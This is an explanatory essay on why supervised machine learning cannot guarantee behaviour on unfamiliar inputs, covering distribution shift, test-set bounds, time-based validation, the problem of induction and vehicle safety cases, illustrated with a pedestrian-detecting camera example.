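# Why supervised machine learning cannot guarantee behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, and what that means for safe deployment

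## Supervised learning and the safety questions asked of it

Supervised machine learning is a way of building a computer program from examples instead of written rules. Developers collect inputs, such as photographs or blood measurements, attach the right answer to each, and let an algorithm search for a function that turns the inputs into the answers. They then use that function on inputs for which nobody has supplied an answer. The method works well for recognising images and speech and for filtering spam, and engineers also use it where a wrong answer can injure someone. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, lists medical imaging, traffic control, self-driving vehicles and avionics among these uses. A good average score is not enough for them, because people also want to know how often the system will do harm and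 what justifies that figure.

### Fitting a function to labelled examples

An imaginary camera component in a car reports ten times a second whether a pedestrian is ahead. Its developers gather images from cars in five cities, all with mild, dry weather. Human annotators give each image x a label y, either "pedestrian ahead" or "clear". The labelled images the algorithm learns from are called the training set.

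The algorithm does not search through every conceivable function from images to labels. Developers fix a family of functions beforehand, usually by choosing the layout of a neural network, a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Each setting of the parameters gives one function h in the family. The developers also choose a loss function L, which assigns a penalty to each answer; in the simplest version a right answer costs 0 and a wrong one costs 1. Training then means adjusting the parameters until the average penalty over the m training examples is low:

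average training loss = (1/m) × [ L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ) ]

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. The developers want to lower the risk itself, which is the expected loss over the whole population of images that the component could receive. Nobody has that population, so they use the average over the training set as a stand-in. With penalties of 0 and 1, the risk is the probability of a wrong answer, Pr[h(x) ≠ y].

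A low training loss proves little by itself, because a large network can nearly memorise its examples. Developers therefore keep some of the labelled images, called the held-out test set, out of training and score the finished model on them. If the component gets 100 of 10,000 held-out images wrong, its test error is 1 per cent.

Going from "1 per cent of these 10,000" to "about 1 per cent from now on" requires assuming that all examples, past and future, are "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that tomorrow's images come from the same source as the training images, with the same frequencies of crowds, night scenes and empty roads. "Independent" means that one example carries no information about the next. Images from a car's camera routinely violate independence because successive video frames are nearly identical, so 10,000 frames from one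 afternoon are much weaker evidence than 10,000 from separate trips.

Where the assumption holds, learning theory offers real guarantees. They depend on it completely, though. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, liken the condition to an exam that contains only the types of problem covered in class. (That a test score describes recorded cases, whatever one assumes about later ones, is a limit with consequences of its own.)

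The loss function usually measures an abstract distance between the predicted and true values, not anything like loss of life, as *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) points out. If the penalty is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for any error, missing a child counts the same as reporting a pedestrian where there is only a shadow. Developers can raise the penalty for misses, but the result is still an average, which can be good even when the component does badly on some inputs.

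### When the data change

Suppose the manufacturer now sells the car in a sixth city, farther north, with snow, dark winter afternoons and a crowded centre. Images and labels there come from a different distribution. Raschka's *Machine Learning Q and AI* defines "distribution shift" as a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in the real world, and counts it among the most common problems in deploying models.

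Distribution shifts are usually classified by which factor of the joint distribution of images and labels changes and which stays the same. The joint distribution can be factored as p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x), where p(x) is how often each image occurs and p(y | x) is how likely each label is given the image. It can also be factored as p(y) · p(x | y), where p(y) is how often each label occurs and p(x | y) describes what images with that label look like.

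In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs changes while the relation p(y | x) stays the same. For example, snow covers the kerbs in the sixth city, and people wear hoods and carry umbrellas, but an annotator from the original five cities would still label these images correctly. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a cat and dog classifier that is trained on photographs and then has to classify cartoons.

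**Label shift** is a change in how often each label occurs, while images with a given label look as they did before. Suppose the component misses 2 per cent of pedestrians and raises a false alarm on 0.5 per cent of clear images. In the five cities, 10 per cent of images contain a pedestrian ahead, so out of 10,000 images the component misses 20 pedestrians and raises 45 false alarms, an error rate of 0.65 per cent. In the crowded sixth city the share is 40 per cent, so out of 10,000 images it misses 80 pedestrians and raises 30 false alarms. The error rate rises to 1.1 per cent and the number of misses quadruples, although the component is as accurate on each sort of image as it was before.

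**Concept shift** is a change in the relation between input and label, so that the same image should get a different label. For example, annotators may have marked people on electric scooters as vehicles, while the rules in the sixth city treat them as pedestrians. The cause can also be physical. If "ahead" means "within 30 metres" and the cars for the new market have a wider-angle lens, a person who appears the same size in the image is closer than with the old lens. Some images that annotators correctly marked "clear" would, if taken with the new lens, show a person within range. More images from the old cameras cannot fix this, because their labels reflect the old relation between a person's size in the image and their distance.

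A move to a real city would probably bring all of these shifts at once, and the categories overlap even in theory. Dive into Deep Learning notes that a label shift can also be a covariate shift when the input fully determines the label. For example, if every image shows clearly whether a pedestrian is present, more pedestrians means more images with pedestrians in them, so the inputs change while the relation between image and label stays the same.

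A held-out test set may not reveal any of this if its images come from the same source as the training images. The same chapter tells a story similar to the pedestrian example, in which a company building a self-driving car trained its roadside detector partly on synthetic images from a game's rendering engine. The detector did very well on test images from that engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn all the roadside with one simple texture and the detector had learned that texture. The chapter doesn't name the company or give any figures, so the story is an illustration more than evidence. The chapter also describes a case that some of its writers encountered firsthand. A startup that wanted a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could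 have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, but it would have been of little use to a doctor whose healthy and sick patients are both old.

### New examples and new kinds of example

The camera component will hardly ever see the same image twice, which is not in itself a concern. A woman in a green coat on a zebra crossing, in good light, in one of the five cities, is a new example of a familiar kind of scene. The training set held thousands of similar scenes, and the held-out test set measures how well the component handles such scenes. But nothing in the training set resembles a man pulling a child on a sledge through falling snow. The test set came from the same five cities, so it also provides no evidence of how the component would handle him.

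Researchers call an input like the sledge "out-of-distribution", though their definitions vary. Some reserve the term for classes absent from training, as the thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) observes, while others include changes of style, context or domain. Under the narrower definition, the man with the sledge would not qualify, since "pedestrian" was one of the two training labels. The wider definition, which covers any input of a kind that the training data contained rarely or not at all, is more useful for safety. The term only has meaning relative to a stated training distribution, since a model trained on winters in Oslo, for example, would have seen many sledges.

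It is hard to separate familiar camera images from unfamiliar ones by measuring their distance from the training data. The National Academies explain that an image consists of so many numbers that, compared pixel by pixel, every image is far from every other. Many projects also train on data collected for another purpose, so they have no plan that shows what the data cover.

Shifts and unfamiliar inputs can also occur separately. The label shift above involved no new kind of image. Unfamiliar inputs can also appear without a shift, since Varshney and Alemzadeh observe that a training set drawn faithfully from the right distribution can still leave large regions of possible inputs empty, because inputs there are improbable. If only one sledge appeared in the five cities in a decade, the training set could contain no sledges even though the distribution had not changed.

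### What safety engineers ask for

The National Academies, following an international standards guide, define safety risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and treat a system as safe when its risk is below what society tolerates in the given setting. A guarantee in this sense is a justified bound on how often harm occurs under stated conditions, which is weaker than the everyday sense of a promise that harm will not occur. For the camera component, it might be a bound on collisions per million kilometres caused by missed pedestrians, on dry city streets, in daylight, below 50 kilometres an hour. The number is meaningless without these conditions, and there is no reason to rely on it without a justification.

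Such bounds can be very demanding. For commercial jets in 2022, the National Academies cite a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights, which means a person who flew every day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. They also compare an error rate of 5 per cent, which is excellent on the image benchmark ImageNet, with safety standards that require failure rates below 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, for critical subsystems. They give no unit for the second figure, but standards of this kind usually specify dangerous failures per hour of operation, and an error on one image is not necessarily a dangerous failure. Even so, a camera component that judges ten images a second with a 5 per cent error rate gets 1,800 out of 36,000 wrong every hour. Most of those errors would be harmless if the next frame corrected them, but frames a tenth of a second apart look alike, so a component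 that misses a person in one frame may well miss them in the next.

Varshney and Alemzadeh add a second element to the definition, treating safety as reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. Under risk, the outcome is unknown but its probabilities are known, while under epistemic uncertainty some or all of the probabilities are unknown too. Test error under the i.i.d. assumption is a matter of risk, but epistemic uncertainty applies to the component's error rate in a city where nobody has collected images.

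Vehicle engineers call the stated conditions the operational design domain. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines this as the conditions under which a system is specifically designed to function, including restrictions of environment, geography and time of day. One of its examples is a vehicle confined to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. Another is a motorway feature that needs visible lane lines. The feature can use a digital map or follow the car in front if the lines fade for a short stretch, but it must prompt the human to take over if they stay faded. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* says developers have to show that the vehicle drives safely inside its domain, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state.

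An operational design domain is a written description of operating conditions, and it is easy to confuse with the training distribution, which is whatever the cameras happened to record. Many problems arise when a situation fits the description but is missing from the recordings. If the domain is "dry city streets in daylight", a component trained in five cities would still be inside its domain in a sixth city in July. But the sixth city may have trams that let passengers off in the middle of the road, and the training set may contain no such scene.

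Engineers check a system in two ways. Verification tests whether it meets its written specification, for instance whether the component misses no more than 2 per cent of the pedestrians in an agreed set of images. Validation tests whether a system built to that specification does what people need in real use. Even if the component passed verification, a trial in the sixth city might reveal that the specification omitted wheelchair users. Both checks require a usable specification, and writing one for "pedestrian" is harder than it looks. Machine-learning developers use the term "validation set" differently, for a portion of the recorded data on which they compare versions of a model before the final test.

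Regulators have begun to put these terms into law. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, prove that their test environments are credible, and keep monitoring performance after deployment, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules set no fixed performance figures. Under them, the manufacturer must argue in a safety case that its system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", according to the law firm Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument backed by evidence, here from simulation, closed tracks and real roads across the operational design domain.

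### Language models and systems that act

The first phase of training a large language model, called pretraining, has the same form as the pedestrian example. The input is a stretch of recorded text, the label is the word that came next, and training lowers the average loss over a very large number of such pairs. Nobody has to annotate the text, because the labels come from the text itself. The same questions about unfamiliar inputs apply, but they are harder to answer because a model trained on text from across the internet has no real operational design domain, and it is hard to say what its training data cover.

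In reinforcement learning, a system, usually called an agent, takes actions and receives rewards, and training adjusts it towards actions that bring more reward. Unlike in supervised learning, the agent generates part of its own training data by acting. A driving agent that never turns left collects no experience of left turns, and the situations it meets change as its behaviour changes. The assumption that data are drawn independently from one fixed distribution therefore fails during training, before deployment. Many language models go through this kind of training after pretraining.

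A purely supervised model can also change the data it receives when people respond to its decisions. Dive into Deep Learning describes a hypothetical lender whose model has found that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans and applicants in sneakers default. If the lender acts on this, all applicants will soon wear Oxfords without becoming more creditworthy. Pedestrians could similarly change what the camera component sees. Once people in the sixth city notice that these cars always brake for them, some will step into the road when nobody in the training images would have dared.

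## Why a fitted model is a statement about the past

If people in the sixth city start stepping out in front of the cars, the 10,000 held-out images will not show it, because the developers collected them before the first car arrived. The component's test error of 1 per cent measures its performance on those images. It may also be a good forecast for the sixth city, or for next year, but justifying that forecast requires at least one premise that nobody can establish from the images.

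### Retrodiction and prediction

Retrodiction means accounting for outcomes already on record, while prediction concerns outcomes nobody has observed yet. An astronomer retrodicts when she checks her equations against eclipses in old chronicles, and predicts when she uses the same equations to announce next year's eclipse.

The word has no settled use in machine learning, and other fields mean something slightly different by it. *Predicting the Past* (Varnum, Hutcherson and colleagues, 2026) discusses it as a method for historians, few of whom have considered making explicit predictions about the past and testing them. *Human Induction in Machine Learning* (Spelda and Stritecky) applies it to past events that nobody observed. In supervised learning, by contrast, people have observed, labelled and stored the past outcomes.

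Retrodiction describes what the evidence for a model is about, and it is easy to confuse with two faults in the model itself. A model memorises when it stores individual training examples and learns nothing from them that helps with similar ones. It overfits when it does much better on its training examples than on fresh examples from the same source. Grote, Genin and Sullivan give an extreme case in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, where a deep network trained on white noise fits that noise very well and then fails on the next batch. A held-out test exposes both faults, but a model that passes has still only been shown to retrodict. If a component gets 1 per cent wrong on both the training images and the held-out images, it has neither memorised nor overfitted, yet its whole measured success still consists in matching labels that annotators had already written down.

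The model never saw the held-out labels, so it was predicting them, which is why a test score is much more informative than a training score. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting the data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. But the developers already had the held-out labels. Both sets of images came from the same cars in the same months, and the developers chose at random which ones to treat as new.

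To test a prediction fully, the developers would have to freeze the component and then score it on images taken afterwards. Kearnes (2020), in *Pursuing a Prospective Perspective*, makes this distinction between retrospective testing and prospective validation, and objects that retrospective tests leave out the real-world context in which people deploy models. A prospective trial provides better evidence, but once its results are collected, they also describe the past.

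Hardt and Kim (2022), in *Is Your Model Predicting the Past?*, ask the narrower question of when a model that makes forecasts about people predicts an individual's future and when it repeats patterns that existed before that person. Their "backward baselines" are statistical tests of how far a model repeats such patterns, and one version needs only people's background variables and the model's outputs. A lender's model could do well on these tests even though it was fitted only to loans from earlier years.

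### The argument, premise by premise

The case against treating a test score as a guarantee runs as follows:

1. On the day of deployment, all the evidence about the model comes from cases already on record.
2. Training and testing measure how well the model's answers agree with the recorded answers.
3. A claim about errors in use concerns cases outside the record. It follows from the measurements only if the cases in use will resemble the recorded ones in every respect that affects how often the model is wrong.
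4. The record alone cannot establish that resemblance, because it contains no cases from after deployment.

So the test score does not by itself put a bound on errors in use, let alone on harm.

The component might still do very well in the sixth city, and a good score is a better sign than a bad one. The new images don't need to match the old ones in every respect. A change in the colour of the buses, for example, matters only if the component has come to depend on it, but the developers seldom know what the component depends on.

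They can drive to the sixth city and record images there. That is often the right thing to do, and it replaces an assumption with evidence. But the new images only show the city as it is this winter, and the cars will still be driving there in three years, when the city may have built a tram line.

The premise about evidence covers more than labelled images. The manufacturer also knows something about optics, how people walk and what snow does to a lens. This knowledge too rests on past observation, but training and testing use it only indirectly, through developers' choices.

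### What 10,000 test images guarantee

If statisticians may assume the resemblance, they can state exactly how good the test score is. The developers must first fix the component and then draw n test images. The guarantee, in the form that Grote and colleagues give, limits the probability that the model's accuracy differs appreciably from its success rate on the sample. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, supplies the numbers:

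Pr( |measured error − true error| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n), which is about 0.0136 for n = 10,000. With 95 per cent confidence, the measured error is therefore within about 1.4 percentage points of the true error, so a component with a measured error of 1 per cent has a true error below about 2.4 per cent. The inequality is loose when errors are rare because it has to hold for any true error. A calculation specific to 100 errors in 10,000 images gives a range of roughly 0.8 to 1.2 per cent for the true error.

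The 95 per cent applies to the sampling procedure before anyone draws the images. Up to one sample in twenty may give an estimate that is wrong by more than the stated margin, and the developers cannot tell from their own sample whether it is one of these.

The i.i.d. assumption enters the proof twice. Let Zᵢ be 1 if the component gets image i wrong and 0 if it gets it right, let Z̄ be the average of these values, and let R be the true error. R is an average over some source of images, so Zᵢ has the mean R only if image i comes from that source. This is where the proof needs "identically distributed". Next, for any positive number s,

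Pr(Z̄ − R ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−sε) × E[exp(s(Z₁ − R)/n)] × … × E[exp(s(Zₙ − R)/n)]

where E stands for the expected value. The expected value of a product splits up like this only if the images are independent. Each factor is at most exp(s²/8n²). Choosing s = 4nε makes the whole expression as small as possible, namely exp(−2nε²), and counting deviations in both directions doubles it.

The margin can be much wider if the images are not independent. Suppose the 10,000 images are 100 short clips of 100 almost identical frames each. The component will tend to get a whole clip right or a whole clip wrong, so the sample gives about as much information as 100 independent images, and the margin grows from 1.4 to 13.6 percentage points.

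Dropping "identically distributed" has a stranger effect. If the test images come from five cities and the cars drive in the sixth, R is still the error rate in the five cities. The inequality remains perfectly true, but it is about the wrong place. Dietterich (2025) makes the same point in slides for a talk on safety engineering. (Some bounds do allow for a changed distribution, in exchange for other assumptions.)

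The test set must also play no part in choosing the model, a condition that developers routinely break. Grote and colleagues conclude that a test set can be used only once. If developers score 1,000 versions on the same 10,000 images and keep the best, the margin that covers all 1,000 at once is about 2.3 points, provided they settled on those versions beforehand. If they build new versions in response to the scores, that calculation no longer applies.

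### The same bound without probability

Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, rebuild guarantees of this kind without assuming that the data come from any distribution. They begin with two finite sets of data, an old one and a new one, and a model f that somebody has fitted to the old one. A generalisation bound then has the form

error of f on the new data ≤ error of f on the old data + dissimilarity of the new data from the old

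The inequality contains no random quantities. The mathematical work is to find a measure of dissimilarity that makes the inequality true and is still small enough to be useful.

One of their theorems covers models that fit the old data exactly and are the smallest functions that do so, by a chosen measure of size. The mean squared error of such a model on the new data is at most D² × C². D measures how much functions that agree on all the old inputs can still differ on the new ones, relative to the size of the difference between the functions. C is the size of the change in the model after refitting it to the old and new data together.

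A small example illustrates the two factors. Suppose a model estimates a car's braking distance as a weighted sum of the square of its speed and the depth of snow on the road. All the recorded stops took place on dry roads, so snow depth is always 0. The records determine the weight on speed, and the smallest function that fits them gives snow a weight of 0. Now the car brakes on 5 centimetres of snow, and each centimetre in fact adds 4 metres, so the model's estimate is 20 metres too short. In the bound, D is 5, the distance from the new input to the nearest combination of the old ones, and C is 4, the missing weight on snow. The product of their squares is 400, which equals the square of the 20-metre error. We can measure D before the car brakes, but learning C requires data from braking on snow.

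So the theorem gives a number only once the new data's answers are known. Raginsky and Recht introduce probability only afterwards. If the old and new data are independent draws from one distribution, and some function of limited size fits all of it, the bound on the expected error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of examples, as in the standard theory. The assumption about how the data are drawn serves only to make the dissimilarity small on average.

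They also hold that such assumptions "cannot be verified even in principle". A finite record fits many possible sources equally well, including one that never changes and one that changes the day after the record ends. I think they overstate the point slightly when they add that nobody can even test the assumptions empirically.

If the images from December differ from the images from June by more than chance would explain, the developers have good evidence that the images did not all come from a single unchanging source. But if they find no difference, they have learned only about the period from June to December.

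### Splitting the record by time

Developers can run one such check on any record that includes dates by training on the earlier examples and testing on the later ones, instead of shuffling them. The later examples are still in the past, so this too is retrodiction, but it shows whether someone at an earlier date could have relied on the model.

*Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues, 2026) did this with fuel records from a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker, the *Sir Wilfrid Laurier*. The ship's instruments logged a reading every second, and the study used about 3.88 million readings of steady sailing from August 2024 to June 2025. It compared a random 80:20 split of the training portion with a chronological one, using the same models and settings. Random Forest and XGBoost both combine many decision trees, while Ridge is a linear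 regression that penalises large weights. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in fuel use that a model explains. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value is worse. The error is the root-mean-square error in litres per hour.

| Model | R², random split | R², split by time | Error, random split | Error, split by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
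| Random Forest | 0.99 | −0.36 | 17.4 | 187.8 |
| XGBoost | 0.98 | −0.10 | 23.1 | 169.0 |
| Ridge | 0.80 | 0.84 | 77.2 | 65.0 |

Anyone who had looked only at the random split would have picked Random Forest, the worst of the three models on the later data. Repeating the random split ten times would not have helped, because the results hardly changed. Comparing training scores with test scores, the usual check for overfitting, would not have helped either, because the two agreed closely for every model under the random split. Chittamuru and colleagues explain that readings a second apart are nearly identical, so a random split puts a close neighbour of almost every test reading into the training set.

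This is one ship over ten months, and the gap is not always so large. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) reports the same comparison for models that predict whether people will click on an advertisement. The measure is AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random click above a random non-click. A simple logistic regression scored 0.7455 under a random split and 0.7320 under a split by time, and two deep networks lost about as much. The gap also varied with the days and the training window, so there is no standard correction to subtract from a random-split score.

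*Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (2025), a case study on reducing false calls, recommends checking for changes over time before modelling, or at least using the most recent data as the test set. These checks are easy to do and catch changes that have already begun, but they cannot detect a change that starts after the last record.

### Does the argument prove too much?

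This argument seems to apply to bridges too, since engineers know about steel from tests on past steel. If recorded evidence cannot support a claim about a learned model in use, it apparently cannot support a claim about next year's steel either, and the argument gives no special reason to worry about machine learning.

David Hume raised the philosophical problem behind this objection in the eighteenth century. In *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, Ratti argues that much supervised learning is a form of enumerative induction, the step from "every apple so far had seeds" to "the next apple will have seeds". The conclusion can be false even when the premise is true. People usually justify this step by assuming that nature is uniform, so that the future will resemble the past. Pointing out that this assumption has held so far does not support it, because that reasoning already relies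 on the assumption.

Uniformity is also too vague to single out a prediction, since tomorrow could resemble today in having blue skies but differ in having seedless apples. Nelson Goodman later turned this problem into a famous riddle. People therefore need further assumptions about which patterns will continue, which Ratti calls "canons of inductive inference". In machine learning, these include the family of functions developers choose and the way they prepare the data.

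The objection is right that predictions in other sciences are also uncertain. The argument counts against learned models in particular only if other sciences have more support for the claim that the future will resemble the past.

In a 2022 blog post, *epistemology and adversarial attacks*, the astrophysicist David Hogg complained that the only standard of truth for a machine-learning model is its performance on a finite set of held-out data, usually from the same distribution as the training data. He gave the example of adversarial attacks, which are deliberate changes to an input, often too slight for people to notice, that make a model answer wrongly. He argued that industry treats a successful attack as an oddity, whereas in much of natural science it would invalidate the method, because it shows that the model is not doing what people expected.

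Hogg and Villar (2024) develop this complaint at length in *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?* They argue that a theory in physics has to fit the data, but should also explain data in several domains and connect with other well-confirmed principles, such as conservation laws. They say general relativity won acceptance quickly less because it explained a few anomalous observations than because it resolved paradoxes in the older theory of gravity and fitted emerging ideas about fields and geometry. They also claim that Ptolemy's model of the planets predicted held-out data as accurately as Kepler's. That example is doubtful, since Kepler's tables of 1627 were far more accurate than the older ones, but the general point does not depend on it.

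The braking example shows why knowing a mechanism is valuable for safety. An engineer who knows that braking distance depends on speed, friction and slope can measure the friction of a snowy road and calculate the distance for a road on which no car has braked. The evidence for the formula comes from across mechanics, not just from the manufacturer's own test drives. The engineer also knows from the formula which quantities to watch. Nobody can get a comparable list from the millions of parameters in the camera component.

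Scientific theories have also survived riskier tests than a held-out set. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's theory to work out where an unknown planet should be, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to the predicted place. The theory could have failed this test badly, whereas testing the component on ten thousand more images from the same five cities gives it much less opportunity to fail.

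Predictions based on a well-tested mechanism can also fail on a new case. After correctly predicting Neptune from Newton's laws, Le Verrier used similar reasoning to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, and predicted a planet that does not exist. General relativity later explained the oddity. Conversely, people can have good reason to rely on something without knowing its mechanism. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone explained how it works.

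The icebreaker study's results are also mixed. Chittamuru and colleagues also fitted a physics formula for the ship's resistance and tested it on a later part of the record. Its error was 86 litres per hour, lower than that of any tuned tree model with the same inputs, but the plain linear models had even lower errors.

Hogg and Villar exclude engineering questions from their argument, because machine learning can obviously be useful there without giving anyone understanding. Their criticism is therefore not an objection to a pedestrian detector, which is an engineering product. Understanding still makes a difference of degree in engineering, because people who know why a system works can say which changes would matter and watch for them. Developers of a learned component can sometimes do this in part, using what they know about cameras and streets, but they cannot learn it from the test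 score.

### Reliability and knowledge

Spelda and Stritecky describe the usual practice as a contract between people and a trained model, in which people allow the model's deployment once it reaches an acceptable accuracy on the test set. They distinguish two inferences that the contract combines. The model generalises from training examples to further examples, and people generalise from the environments they have seen to the ones where they will use the model. The measured accuracy holds beyond the test set only if the people's inference is also right.

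They argue that learning theory cannot justify that human inference because its theorems already assume i.i.d. data or something similar, so using them to show that the next environment will be like the last one is circular. They turn instead to the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who gives up on proving that any method is reliable and asks which method is the best available. He proposes keeping a running record of how well competing methods have done and combining their predictions, giving more weight to the more successful ones. With m methods and n rounds, and success measured from 0 to 1, this strategy's success rate is at most 1.78 × √(ln m / n) below that of the best single method. For 10 methods and 10,000 rounds that is about 2.7 percentage points, and the proof requires no assumption about the future.

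This result is valid but of limited use to a safety engineer. It compares the strategy with the best method on the list, so if every method on the list misses children on sledges, the strategy may miss them too. It also requires people to learn the right answer after each round, and with cars they would learn some of those answers from collisions.

Other philosophers defend computational reliabilism, the view that people may trust a system with a history of correct outputs if certain safeguards are in place. Grote and colleagues list these as verification and validation, tests under varied conditions, a history of successful use, and the judgement of experts. They doubt that these safeguards are enough for machine learning. Deep networks lack the theory needed for formal assurances. The safeguards also depend on a field having settled standards of evidence, which the arrival of machine learning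 in medicine or the courts tends to unsettle.

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that reliability would not be enough even if one could establish it. A model that almost never reports a disease found in 2 per cent of patients is right about 98 per cent of the time but gives a doctor almost no information. His main example, which follows research from 2021, is a hospital that trains a model to detect Covid-19 from chest x-rays. The positive and negative images come from two different collections, and images in one collection tend to have more space above the patient's shoulders. The model learns to use that space and performs excellently in testing.

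Vandenburgh compares a correct diagnosis from such a model to reading the right time off a stopped clock. Neither is knowledge, which on a widely held view requires that a belief could not easily have been wrong. Philosophers call this the safety condition, though it is unrelated to accidents. If someone looks at 8:14 at a clock that stopped at 8:14, their belief about the time is true, but if they had looked two minutes later, it would have been false. Likewise, the model might have given a different answer about the same lungs if the radiographer had positioned the patient a little differently.

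This lets developers check whether the answer stays right when they change details that should not matter, which an average score does not show. But someone has to decide which changes are small enough to count. A different position in front of the x-ray machine surely counts, and a different hospital probably does. It is much less clear whether a new variant of the virus counts, and deciding that requires some knowledge of the disease.

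## Why the data do not settle what a model does on new kinds of input

Vandenburgh's hospital model detected Covid-19 from the space above patients' shoulders. A model that relied on the lungs could have given the same answers on every image in both collections, and the two models' scores on those images would then have been identical. For any finite set of examples, many functions fit equally well but give different answers on other inputs, so something besides the examples has to determine which function training produces.

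### Cats, dogs and a red pixel

Aaronson and colleagues illustrate this with a simple example. A network learns to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, and in every training photograph the top-left pixel happens to be red. The network then receives a photograph whose top-left pixel is yellow. The training photographs fit a function that depends only on the animal, but they also fit one that names the right animal when the pixel is red and the wrong one when it is not.

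| Animal | Top-left pixel | In the training data? | Animal alone | Swap if the pixel is not red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Red | Yes | Cat | Cat |
| Dog | Red | Yes | Dog | Dog |
| Cat | Yellow | No | Cat | Dog |
| Dog | Yellow | No | Dog | Cat |

If x is the animal (0 for a cat, 1 for a dog) and y is the pixel (0 for red, 1 for yellow), the two functions are x and x ⊕ y, where ⊕ means "exclusive or" and gives 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. The pixel is red in the held-out photographs too, so both functions would score 100 per cent on them, but the swapping function, x ⊕ y, would get every yellow-pixel photograph wrong. A network can represent either function about equally easily.

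Nobody, including Aaronson and colleagues, seriously expects a real classifier to fail like this. This confidence comes from a belief about which functions training tends to produce. It cannot come from the photographs, which fit both functions, or from theorems that rely on the i.i.d. assumption.

### Grue

Goodman's riddle of 1946 has the same structure. A stone is "grue" if it is green and somebody has examined it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet the first implies that the next emerald out of the ground will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue. *Goodman’s new riddle of induction*, an introduction to the problem, concludes that instances do not confirm every generalisation they fit.

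A preference for simpler hypotheses does not rule out "grue", even though the word seems contrived to us. Aaronson and colleagues set out Goodman's argument with a dated version, in which "grue" means green until 1 January 2030 and blue from then on, and "bleen" means the reverse. People who had grown up with these two words would have to define green as "grue until 2030 and bleen from then on", so to them green would be the contrived word, with a date in its definition. Because the two vocabularies mirror each other exactly, which hypothesis looks simpler depends on the vocabulary one starts with.

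Designers could in principle do the same to the image classifier by building a network whose basic quantities made the swapping function easy to express and the plain one complicated. If they trained this network on the red-pixel photographs, it would learn the swapping function.

Goodman's solution was that people should make predictions using the words with the better record. They have used "green" in many successful predictions and "grue" in none, so he called "green" entrenched. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (2022) argues that this does not solve the riddle. Even if it did, it would be of limited use to developers, because entrenchment is a record of what has worked so far.

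### The no-free-lunch theorem

The cat and dog table has four rows and two possible answers for each, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible functions. The training photographs fix the answers in the red rows. Four functions remain:

| Function | Cat, yellow pixel | Dog, yellow pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Animal alone | Cat | Dog |
| Always "cat" if yellow | Cat | Cat |
| Always "dog" if yellow | Dog | Dog |
| Swap if yellow | Dog | Cat |

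For a cat with a yellow pixel, two of the four labellings give "cat" and two give "dog". If all four were equally likely to be the true labelling, any guess about that cat would be right half the time. No learning method could do better, because all four produce the same training set.

The general result is the no-free-lunch theorem, and the best-known version is David Wolpert's, from 1996. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version that needs only counting. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible labels, and the training data contain the right labels for m of the inputs. Then exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions agree with the data. For any input outside the data and any label, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of those functions, a fraction 1/k, give the input that label. So, averaged over all the functions that fit the data, every learning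 method is right on unseen inputs with probability 1/k.

Their own example shows how little the advice to pick a simple rule settles. Inputs and labels are the numbers from 0 to 18, and arithmetic wraps round at 19 as hours do on a clock. The data are 4 → 4, 8 → 8 and 11 → 11, which about 288 quintillion functions fit. Most people would guess f(x) = x, which sends 0 to 0. But

f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

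fits as well, because the product is zero at all three observed points, and this function sends 0 to 9. Learning theory recommends choosing from a small family of functions, so that a good fit is unlikely to be luck. The straight lines ax + b form a family of 19² = 361 functions, and f(x) = x is one of them. The rules x³ − 4x² + ax + b also form a family of 361, and the strange function is one of those. The cubic family looks rigged, and Ebtekar and colleagues did construct it from the data, but its size does not give that away.

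A standard measure of the size of a family of functions is its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. We can make a second family from all the functions that a cat-or-dog network can represent by reversing each function's answer whenever the top-left pixel is yellow. Both families have the same VC dimension, so the classical theorems give them the same guarantee.

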